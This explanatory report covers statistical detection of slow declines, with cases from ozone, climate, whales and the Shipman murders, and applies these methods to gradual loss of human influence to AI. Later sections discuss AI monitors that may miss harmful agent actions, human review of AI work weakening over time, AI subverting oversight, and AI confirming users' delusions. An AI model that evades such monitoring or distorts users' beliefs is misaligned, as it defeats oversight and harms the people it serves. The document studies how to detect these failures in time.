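Recovery is harder to detect than the loss was, because the chlorine compounds stay in the atmosphere for decades and ozone returns slowly. If ozone at Tateno recovered at 1 percent per decade, a third of the rate in the example, the formula gives a detection time of about 28 years. In later records, clear signs of recovery appeared early in the upper stratosphere, where ozone responds strongly to chlorine. Outside the polar regions, total ozone has risen so little that the trend is still hard to separate from natural variation.

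### Has global warming accelerated?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the planet is warming, but they disagree about whether the rate of warming has recently increased. To find out, an analyst has to compare two slopes, one of them from a short stretch at the end of the record.

Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for changes of slope in four records of global average temperature up to 2023. Each record had a single bend between 1967 and 1973 when the fitted lines had to meet, and a single break in 1963 when they could jump. Warming sped up at that point from at most 0.004°C a year to between 0.017 and 0.020°C a year. Neither type of fit showed a later change in any record.

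They also fitted a model that ignored autocorrelation, to show what would go wrong. In HadCRUT, a British temperature record, it produced extra changes in 2000 and 2012, with faster warming after the second. The model's residuals were strongly correlated, which violates its central assumption, but an analyst who didn't check them could have concluded that warming had accelerated.

Failing to detect a change in the warming rate is weak evidence that the rate stayed the same, so Beaulieu and colleagues calculated how large a change would have to be to be statistically significant. In the HadCRUT temperature record since 1970, the strongest candidate for a change was in 2012. Warming averaged 0.019°C a year up to then and 0.029°C a year afterwards, an increase of 53 percent. Given the search over possible dates, the later rate would have had to reach 0.039°C a year, about double the earlier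 one, for the change to be significant.

The table gives the smallest increase that would be detectable in HadCRUT, depending on when the faster warming began and when the record ends:

| Start of faster warming | Record ends 2024 | Record ends 2030 | Record ends 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |
| 2015 | 133% | – | – |

Waiting for more data helps a lot in detecting a change in slope in 2010, but much less for one in 1990, because that comparison depends on the slope from 1970 to 1990 and new data can't lengthen that period.

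Other researchers had estimated higher recent rates but could not show that the increase was significant. A study by the climate scientist James Hansen estimated 0.27°C per decade for the years after 2010, and the annual *Indicators of Global Climate Change* report estimated the same rate for 2015–24. That is about 40 percent above HadCRUT's earlier rate, well short of the increase required in the table.

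In 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf published the paper *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, they used the same statistical method as Beaulieu but first removed the effects of natural drivers of temperature, such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Beaulieu and colleagues had suggested accounting for El Niño to reduce the noise and allow earlier detection.

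The two findings are compatible. In the unadjusted record, a change in 2015 had to exceed 133 percent to be detectable by 2024, so a near doubling (an increase of a little under 100 percent) would have gone unnoticed. The detectable change is roughly proportional to the noise. To make an increase of 90 percent detectable, the noise must fall by about a third, so the natural drivers must account for a little over half of its variance.

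More data also helps, but slowly. Extending the record from nine to ten years after the change lowers the threshold by roughly 15 percent, and reaching 90 percent by waiting alone would take about three more years. The test stayed the same and the newer observations probably made a smaller difference, so the main change was in the noise.

The adjustment assumes that analysts have correctly estimated the effect of each driver from the temperature record. An error in that estimate can leave natural warming in the recent years or remove real acceleration. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, is still less sure that warming has accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. The article also quotes a scientist who considers the acceleration detectable but says it "remains unclear" how much of the past decade's extra warming is a response to outside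 causes such as greenhouse gases. A discussion on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2026) reports only "some evidence for acceleration".

A different indicator may settle the question sooner than a better test would. In October 2024, a scientist responding to Beaulieu's paper through the Science Media Centre, a British press service, pointed out that satellite and ocean measurements already showed the Earth gaining heat at a steadily increasing rate. Those measurements fluctuate less from year to year than surface temperature does.

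### Whales that could halve unnoticed

Under the US Marine Mammal Protection Act, a population that has fallen by half can qualify as "depleted". In *Lessons from Monitoring Trends in Abundance of Marine Mammals*, Taylor, Martinez and colleagues (2007) asked how often the surveys of the time would detect a fall of that size over 15 years, or about 4.5 percent a year. They assumed a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

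| Group | Populations | Steep declines missed |
|---|---|---|
| Large whales | 23 | 72% |
| Beaked whales | 11 | 90% |
| Dolphins, porpoises and small whales | 69 | 78% |
| Seals and sea lions counted on land | 13 | 5% |
| Seals surveyed on ice | 5 | 100% |
| Polar bears and sea otters | 6 | 55% |

The surveys would have missed about 70 percent of these declines, weighted by the number of populations. The exception is animals that observers can count while they are on land, for which surveys are much more precise.

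A simple example shows how such a large decline can go undetected. Suppose a ship surveys a whale population four times, five years apart, and each estimate has an error of about 30 percent. If the population halves over those 15 years, the fitted decline is typically only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Fitting a line to four points also leaves just two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, which raises the 5 percent threshold to 2.9 standard errors. The test therefore detects the halving 32 percent of the time.

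More surveys can increase the power to detect a trend, but they take time and money. *Detecting population trends for US marine mammals* examined three well-studied populations of killer whales, belugas and humpbacks, and found that detecting trends with high power required seven surveys over more than ten years.

The other remedy is to act on weaker evidence. In the example, raising the significance level from 5 to 20 percent lowers the threshold to 1.1 standard errors and raises the chance of detection from 32 to 76 percent. It also quadruples the number of false alarms among stable populations.

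If one population in ten is in steep decline, the looser test has the lower expected harm as long as a missed decline is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is probably much higher when the loss is irreversible, because a fishery closed by a false alarm can reopen after the next survey, while an extinct population cannot recover. The conventional 5 percent level does not account for this difference, and with poor data it favours inaction.

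A good objection to loosening the test is that a larger share of alarms will be false. If one population in ten is declining, only about 30 percent of alarms at the 20 percent level are real, compared with about 40 percent at the 5 percent level. If each alarm leads to an expensive closure, people may soon stop responding. The argument for acting on weaker evidence is therefore strongest when the first response is cheap and reversible, such as an extra survey or a temporary catch limit.

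*Potential biological removal*, a measure used in US law, doesn't require a detected trend. It is the largest number of animals that people can kill each year, including by accident, while the population can still grow. Its formula uses a deliberately low estimate of population size, so imprecise surveys lead to stricter limits. With a trend test, imprecise surveys instead delay protection, because they make a decline harder to prove.

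### Bristol and Shipman

In both medical cases, a death rate stayed too high for years, so statisticians looked for a persistent excess over the expected rate. Such an excess is easier to detect than a drift that starts from zero.

The first case was children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), written for the public inquiry, compared the hospital's outcomes from 1984 to 1995 with those of other specialist centres. Raw death rates are a poor basis for such a comparison because a hospital that accepts sicker children will have more deaths. A *risk-adjusted* test accounts for this by giving each operation its own expected risk.

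In a test for a doubling of the odds of death, a patient whose risk is 10 percent with average care would have a risk of 18 percent if the odds had doubled. A death therefore adds log(0.18/0.10), or 0.60, to the evidence of a doubling, and a survival subtracts 0.10. For a patient with a 50 percent risk, a death adds only 0.29 and a survival subtracts 0.41. This keeps the test from penalising a surgeon who takes on difficult cases for the deaths expected among them.

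If the odds have doubled and every patient has a 10 percent baseline risk, the log-likelihood ratio grows by about 0.03 per operation on average. Reaching a ratio of 5 takes around 160 operations, or more than three years at a centre that performs 50 a year.

The second case was Harold Shipman, an English family doctor (GP) who murdered patients for more than 20 years. The inquiry into his crimes identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe how a risk-adjusted CUSUM compares the deaths among a doctor's patients with the number expected from other doctors' records. If the chart tests for a doubled death rate, each period changes the sum by

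```
0.69 × observed deaths − expected deaths
```

where 0.69 is log(2). Even with a death rate of exactly twice the expected one, the sum takes about 26 deaths to reach 5. About 13 of those are excess deaths.

A version of this test would have raised the alarm about Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. By then he had killed 64 of the victims whom the inquiry later identified. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that this was possible only in theory, because no one had data on death rates by GP. Linking existing records later produced such data, but only from 1993 onward.

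The researchers then tested the method on 1,009 GPs, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Twelve, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. The other 11 had an unusual share of deaths in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. At the same rate, monitoring all of the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have flagged about 300 GPs besides Shipman over those seven years.

The number of doctors flagged depends on the threshold. *Shipman repeat*, a press report on the published study, gives 33 doctors above the line, which would scale up to more than 850 others nationwide. It also reports a 97 percent success rate and a 5 percent rate of false alarms. But chance was a minor problem, because most of the 32 other alarms probably came from poor data or from patients in nursing homes and hospices. Those patients did die at a high rate, so a higher threshold would not have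 solved the problem, and investigators needed to know more about the patients instead.

Using other doctors as the baseline made detection possible without any record of Shipman's practice before the murders. But if death rates had risen slowly among all GPs at once, the expected number of deaths would have risen too, and no chart would have signaled.

Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have run monthly CUSUM charts on 122 diagnoses and procedures in English hospitals, using data the hospitals already collect for administration, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. This monitoring system grew out of the work on Bristol. Soon after it started, its alerts helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

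### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Main noise | Baseline | Frequency | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Monthly variation, instrument changes | The station's own record | Monthly | Decades of extra UV |
| Faster warming | El Niño and other natural swings | Slope since about 1970 | Yearly averages | Damage that is largely permanent |
| Marine mammals | Errors in counting | The first few surveys | Often years apart | Possible extinction |
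| Bristol and Shipman | Chance, differences between patients | Other hospitals or doctors | Each operation or death | Avoidable deaths |

The ozone trend at Tateno is more likely to be detected than the whale decline in the example above, mainly because ozone is measured more often. The whale decline has a slope of 0.77σ per observation, about a hundred times that of the ozone trend. But four whale surveys give a 32 percent chance of detection, while the 163 readings taken over 13.6 years at Tateno give a 90 percent chance.

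Better information usually helped more than a better test. Climate scientists gained sensitivity by removing variation they could explain, and the medical statisticians could judge a doctor only because they had figures for hundreds of others. Whale researchers have fewer such options, although the losses they are trying to detect are the hardest to reverse. Where managers cannot afford more surveys, the main way left to catch more declines is to loosen the threshold, which also causes more false alarms.

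## What could be measured as human influence?

Human influence has no natural unit, unlike whale populations or ozone levels. Anyone who wants to monitor it has to choose an *influence indicator*, a series of measurements that stands in for how much people still shape outcomes in some domain.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work to run. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace people. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. Losses in one system spread to the others, for example when companies spend their new wealth on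 shaping laws and public opinion. This could happen without a power-seeking AI or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Eventually, people could be unable to command resources, affect outcomes or reverse the process.

People might grow richer for much of that time, so the usual economic statistics could look healthy.

### Use, delegation, dependence and influence

Most of the available data show how much people use AI, or how much they hand over to it. Neither shows that they have lost influence. The table shows the difference for a city that brings AI into its budgeting:

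| Stage | What happens in the city |
|---|---|
| Use | Officials ask an AI to summarise last year's budget. |
| Delegation | The AI drafts the new budget, and the council amends and approves it. |
| Dependence | The council could no longer produce a budget on time without the AI. |
| Loss of influence | Voters elect a council with different priorities, and the budget comes out much the same. |

A city can stay at any of these stages, and delegating may well increase its council's power. Powerful people delegate the most. A president who insisted on reading every file would control less of the government than one with a good staff.

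Some evidence from programming supports this view. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. Kulveit and colleagues also see a use for delegation, and suggest developing AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests.

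But delegation extends people's power only if they can recognise bad work and take the task back. Recognising it requires attention, which doesn't grow with the number of agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so employees have begun to build tools for monitoring the agents instead.

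People who still have the skill to do a task may be unable to take it back from AI. If a company's rivals all use AI and work several times faster, the company depends on AI however capable its staff are. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make delegation permanent.

Loss of influence is harder to observe than the other stages because it concerns what would have happened if people had wanted something else. In the city, someone would need to compare budgets before and after voters changed their minds, because no statistic on AI's share of the drafting could reveal the loss.

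### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues list indicators for the economy, culture and politics, and acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. For most of their indicators, there is also no established series:

| Proposed indicator | Is there a long, consistent series? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes, over many decades, though estimates differ |
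| AI's share of GDP | No, standard national accounts have no such category |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | No |
| Wealth of AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Partly: company values go back decades, but the classification is new |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | No |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | No, only recent data |
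| Complexity of legislation | Not a standard one, but analysts could build it from old laws |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | No |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Partly: turnout has long records, the effect of votes on policy much less so |

The labour share is the best of these as a time series. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending at a fairly stable 70 percent or so. This stability makes a drift easier to detect, but it partly depends on definitions, such as how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay for work. US government estimates of the labour share also fell by several percentage points in the 2000s, long before AI could do much office work, so a further fall would have several possible causes.

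The labour share also measures only one source of influence. It stays the same if a doctor moves from making diagnoses to approving an AI's diagnoses at the same salary, even though the doctor may have less influence. Conversely, it could fall while people who live on dividends and public payments still control their government through elections. A falling labour share does show that workers have less to withhold in a strike, which is an important part of the argument.

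AI's share of GDP would measure AI's influence instead of humans', but falling prices could hide its growth. If the price of an AI task falls by 90 percent and companies buy five times as many, their spending on AI halves while AI does five times as much work. A statistician could count tasks instead of money, but would then have to decide how many customer emails equal one investment decision.

For culture, the share of content made by people has an unusually firm baseline, because people wrote nearly everything published before about 2020. Measuring the share since then requires recognising AI text, which gets harder as AI writing improves, so the measurement error would drift along with the share itself. Many works also combine human and AI contributions. One novelist may let an AI draft every chapter but still decide what the book is about, while another may write every sentence but follow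 a plot that an AI proposed.

Legislation is easier to measure consistently, because software can score the laws of 1950 and 2026 with the same formula. Kulveit and colleagues propose legal complexity as a proxy for how well people can understand the law. Yet laws can grow more complex without any help from AI, and an AI that explains them in plain words could help citizens understand them better even as the complexity score rises.

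Turnout has the longest record of the political measures, but it doesn't measure whether votes change anything. To measure that, researchers could compare opinion polls with the laws that follow and check whether the connection weakens. This comparison comes closest to the definition of influence in the city example, but each election or change of opinion supplies only one or two observations.

### What conversations with Claude show

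The closest thing to a direct time series covers individual users of one AI assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Deferring to someone else or losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is no less empowered.

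Sharma and colleagues mainly measure the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values. There is potential for *reality distortion* when an AI confirms a user's delusion, for *value judgment distortion* when users let the AI decide what is right or wrong, and for *action distortion* when they hand over personal decisions or messages. The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and had the model Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

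Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe form occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential appears in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

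Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

#### The rise in 2025

One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They analysed 563,612 of these, about 42,857 from each month from October 2024 through October 2025 and 6,475 from November 2025.

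All three kinds of potential rose over the period, most steeply after May 2025. By November, mild potential for reality distortion had reached about 5 percent of rated conversations, and moderate signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress, about 4 percent. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs rose to about 1 percent in August and then partly declined.

Sampling noise can't explain a rise like this. With 42,857 conversations in a month, the 95 percent margin of error on a share of 5 percent is only 0.2 percentage points. The scoring also didn't become more lenient, since the same model scored every month with the same instructions.

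The series is weak because it covers only conversations that users chose to rate. About 5 percent of rated conversations had mild potential for reality distortion in November, compared with about 1.7 percent of all conversations in the December sample. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that people who give feedback have rather different conversations from everyone else. If that group changes, the series can rise while ordinary use stays the same.

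Suppose that 8 percent of personal conversations and 0.5 percent of coding conversations have disempowerment potential, and that these rates stay constant. If the personal share of rated conversations grows from 10 to 30 percent, with coding making up the rest, the overall rate rises from 1.25 to 2.75 percent. Sharma and colleagues checked for this effect and found that high-risk topics had become more common, but the rates within those topics had risen too, so the change of topics wasn't the whole explanation. A change of users within a topic could still explain the rest, for example if people in a crisis became more likely to rate their conversations about relationships.

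Another of their explanations is that better models give people less to complain about. If people submit fewer ratings for broken code, other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the rated ones. The thumbs-up rate allows a rough check. It rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, but had already reached 81.5 percent by May 2025. Even if none of the disliked conversations had any disempowerment potential, the fall in their share after May would have raised the overall rate of disempowerment potential by only about a thirtieth. Fewer complaints alone therefore explain little of the steep part of the rise. This check doesn't rule out a change in which successful conversations people rate.

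One obvious possible cause of the increase is Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, but the increase unfolded over several months instead of appearing at once. New models can also attract new users, and people may have grown more willing to tell an AI about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes, and no change-point method could do so from the same data, because each would produce a rise at around the same time.

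They also found that the high-risk topics were most popular in the months when their disempowerment rates were highest, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. This is weak evidence that users prefer such conversations, because any two series that both climb over 14 months have a high correlation, even if they are unrelated.

Users' ratings offer better evidence. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of problem, because some of the most affected users are pleased.

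A monthly random sample of all conversations, scored by the same model, would remove the bias from ratings. The results would still be affected by changes in who uses Claude, and the sample would not cover the work that people increasingly give to agents outside the chat window. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed the data and methods of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, because chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI".

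Even a perfect series of this kind would cover only part of the concern. As Sharma and colleagues point out, people can see the world accurately and act on their own values in circumstances that don't match those values. For example, well-informed citizens could keep acting on their values while their votes and work mattered less each year.

### Delegated research inside AI companies

Delegation has gone especially far at the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, proposes that the public be able to see how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

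The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* by IT之家 (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26 percent figure. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but more than 90 percent involved at least collaboration with AI.

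OpenAI published a different measure in November. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied a lot with the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running the models.

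Such changes are noticeable without a CUSUM chart. Even if each month's figure came from only 200 tasks, the rise from 23 to 46 percent would be about five standard errors. The difficulty is working out what the changes mean for human influence.

The measures are part of the difficulty. Anthropic's figure includes only work above a certain level of automation. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest change in each could move a large share of them above it by August. OpenAI's figure depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. As researchers learn what agents can't do, they may stop assigning those tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also assign harder tasks, which would lower it.

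The larger question is which decisions people still make. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post with the same main title, states that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. If so, OpenAI's researchers may direct more research than before while doing less of it themselves. Wilmers and colleagues found something similar at Anthropic, where the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools.

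Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from carrying out given tasks to choosing which problems to work on. Measures of the early stages will soon be of little use. Claude already wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, and once that share nears 100 percent it can barely rise, whatever happens to human influence over the choice of problems. Decisions about what to work on are much harder to count. A manager may formally approve every experiment but rely on an AI's summary each time, and the record of approvals would look the same as before.

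Outsiders also have trouble checking the figures. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic to examine how far AI was speeding up research there. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

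Independent research on ordinary use has only just begun. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research by groups at Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere on roughly 250,000 conversations. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks. This is compatible with the finding that people make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions, because someone can delegate an important task and still decide what it is for.

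### Override rates and long-run behaviour

An *override rate*, the share of an AI's proposals that people change or reject, seems to be a closer measure of human influence than a count of delegated tasks. But it can fall either because the AI makes fewer errors or because reviewers catch fewer of them. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 10 percent of its proposals and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so they override 8 percent of proposals. The rate would fall to 4 percent if the AI improved and made half as many errors, or if the AI stayed the same and tired reviewers caught half as many.

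A company could tell these cases apart by planting errors and recording how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors serve as a fixed reference, like the metal block used to check a drifting scale. They would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, which gets harder as those mistakes become subtler.

The published figures on overrides mostly describe machines that check other machines. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitor stopped about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 20,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000. The low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

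The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied contain something like an override rate for ordinary users. In those that a classifier rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential, users rarely pushed back, though they did so somewhat more often when the AI told them what to do than when it judged right and wrong. Because the classifier had already picked out these conversations as worrying, they don't give a rate for AI advice in general.

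*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes further measures for AI companies, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI subverts oversight. OpenAI's November post covers researchers' time and the cost of agents relative to human labour. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Incident counts are harder to compare, because a company that searches more thoroughly will find more incidents.

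The largest gap is in evidence of how the same people change over months or years. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user was checking less, asking for bigger decisions or giving up other sources of advice. In its summary, Anthropic recommends interviews, studies across several sessions and randomised trials. Anthropic's employee data do follow the same people over time, but they record output, which could rise whether employees were gaining power or becoming more dependent.

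| Proposed measure | Data so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human override rate | Pushback in selected chats | Whether the AI improved or people stopped checking |
| Automatic blocking of agents | August 2026, one company | How many harmful actions the monitor misses |
| Planted errors | No published series | Whether the errors resemble real ones |
| Cost of AI relative to researchers | OpenAI, 2026 | Who decides how to use it |
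| Same people over time | Output at Anthropic | Whether they could still work without AI |

Dependence on AI is probably the easiest of these gaps to fill. A company could pick teams at random, have them work without AI for one week every quarter, and record how much longer the same kinds of task take and how many more errors get through. If the delays and extra errors grew over time, that would show that taking work back from AI was becoming harder. The weeks without AI would also cost the company more, so the firms with the most to learn from the test would have the strongest reason to stop it.

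## What would it take to detect a slow loss of human influence in time?

Suppose a government agency uses AI to draft its decisions on benefit claims, and officials review every draft. To check whether the review still works, an auditor plants 400 errors in the drafts each quarter and records the share that officials catch. The share starts at 80 percent and falls by 1 point a year as the officials come to trust the AI. The agency and its numbers are imaginary throughout this section, which uses them to work through a monitoring design from start to finish.

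*Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives a reason to choose an indicator of this kind. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They found that oversight degrades as AI agents prove useful, because operators review the output less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Detecting this requires watching how people respond to the AI as well as what it does.

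### How long the alarm takes

With 400 planted errors and a catch rate of 80 percent, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 2 points. A fall of 1 point a year is 0.25 points a quarter, so θ is 0.25/2, or 0.125. For a trend test with 80 percent power, the earlier formula gives

```
n ≈ (12 × 2.8² / 0.125²)^(1/3) ≈ 18 quarters
```

That is four and a half years, by which time the officials catch 75.5 percent of the errors.

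This calculation treats quarterly noise as independent, which is reasonable if it all comes from the luck of which errors the auditor plants. But noise from workload and staff turnover carries over from one quarter to the next. Suppose the auditor plants so many errors that luck hardly matters, but workload and turnover still move the rate by 2 points, with φ = 0.6. The variance of the fitted slope is then four times as large, and the test needs about 29 quarters, or just over seven years.

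A CUSUM-type chart could be faster. If the auditor accepts one false alarm in 20 years, ARL0 is 80 quarters, and the cube-root law gives a delay of about 12 quarters. But that figure comes from a theorem by Liang and colleagues, which assumes a known baseline and, in its main form, independent noise. At φ = 0.6, the delay rises to about 19 quarters. The comparison is also too favorable to the chart, which has a 14 percent chance of a false alarm within 12 quarters.

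The auditor also has no baseline from before the agency adopted AI, because the test plants errors in AI drafts. If the auditor estimates the baseline from the first eight quarters, the standard error is 0.7 points with independent noise and about 1.4 points at φ = 0.6. An error of 1.4 points is as large as the decline over 17 months.

### What better data would buy

The table applies the trend-test formula to several improvements. The left column assumes independent noise and the right column φ = 0.6.

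| Design | Quarters needed, φ = 0 | Quarters needed, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One agency, quarterly | 18 | 29 |
| Half the noise | 11 | 18 |
| Monthly readings | 13 | 29 |
| Four agencies, unrelated noise | 11 | 18 |
| Four agencies, noise correlated at 0.5 | 16 | 25 |
| Four agencies, only one declining | 29 | 46 |
| One agency and a control series | 13 | 21 |

Halving the noise shortens the wait by 37 percent in both columns. If the noise comes from the choice of errors, the auditor can halve it by planting 1,600 errors a quarter instead of 400. Planting more errors doesn't reduce noise from workload and turnover, so the auditor has to measure those causes and adjust for them. The adjustment must explain three quarters of the variance to halve the noise.

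Monthly readings help only if each one adds new information. If the noise is independent, three monthly batches of 400 planted errors are equivalent to one quarterly batch of 1,200. But if a busy spell raises the workload for months at a time, readings a month apart mostly repeat the same information. A correlation of 0.6 between quarters implies one of about 0.84 between months, and tripling the readings then brings detection forward by about two and a half weeks in seven years. Even daily readings would bring it forward by less than three weeks.

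Pooling data from four agencies with unrelated noise has the same effect as halving the noise. But if all four use the same AI model, each update to the model may make errors easier or harder to spot in all of them at once. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between agencies, pooling four agencies shortens the wait by only four quarters instead of eleven, and adding more agencies can't bring it below 23 quarters.

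Pooling can even slow detection. If only one of the four agencies is in decline, their average falls one-fourth as fast with half the noise, and the test takes 46 quarters instead of the 29 it would take on that agency alone. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six detectors on 100 simulated data streams, holding the total evidence of a change constant. The detectors designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one stream changed, while one designed for small changes in many streams improved as more streams changed. The auditor therefore has to guess how widespread a decline will be, or run both kinds of detector.

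Correlated noise helps if the auditor has a second series that shares the noise but not the decline. For example, the same officials might review drafts by human colleagues. A busy quarter would lower both catch rates, while growing trust in the AI should lower only the rate for AI drafts. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two series, subtracting the shared part removes 64 percent of the variance and saves about two years. Halme and Koivunen note that such corrections require an accurate estimate of how the streams normally vary together. If the officials became careless with every draft, the correction would also remove part of the decline.

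### The deadline

Detection is useful only if enough time remains to respond:

```
detection delay + response time < time until the loss is hard to reverse
```

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A planner needs an earlier limit, which at the agency might be the point at which most officials who can decide a claim without AI have retired.

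Suppose the loss becomes hard to reverse once the catch rate has fallen by 10 points, which takes ten years, and that the agency needs four years to agree on a remedy, hire people and train them. With the 29-quarter test, detection and response take more than eleven years, which is too long. Halving the noise brings the total to under nine years. Even then, a test with 80 percent power misses one decline in five. The original design needs about 34 quarters to reach 95 percent power.

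The speed of the decline changes the result in a way that favours slow changes:

| Decline per year | Detection | Detection plus response | Time until a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 11.5 years | 15.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 point | 7.2 years | 11.2 years | 10 years |
| 2 points | 4.5 years | 8.5 years | 5 years |

The design is fast enough for declines of up to about 0.8 points a year. Above 2.7 points a year, the agency would pass the 10-point limit before the test reached 80 percent power, so even an instant response might come too late. Slower declines are easier to catch in time only if the baseline is stable. If the catch rate also wanders like a random walk, they become harder to catch in time.

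No one knows where the limit lies for a real society. Kulveit and colleagues say the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" still need research. Ecosystems show that such limits may become apparent only after a system has passed them. *Detecting shifts in nonlinear dynamics using Empirical Dynamic Modeling with Nested-Library Analysis* cites the River Thames, where nitrate rose sharply and stayed high despite sustained efforts to reduce it, and the central Baltic Sea, whose biological communities have not recovered from an abrupt shift around 1990.

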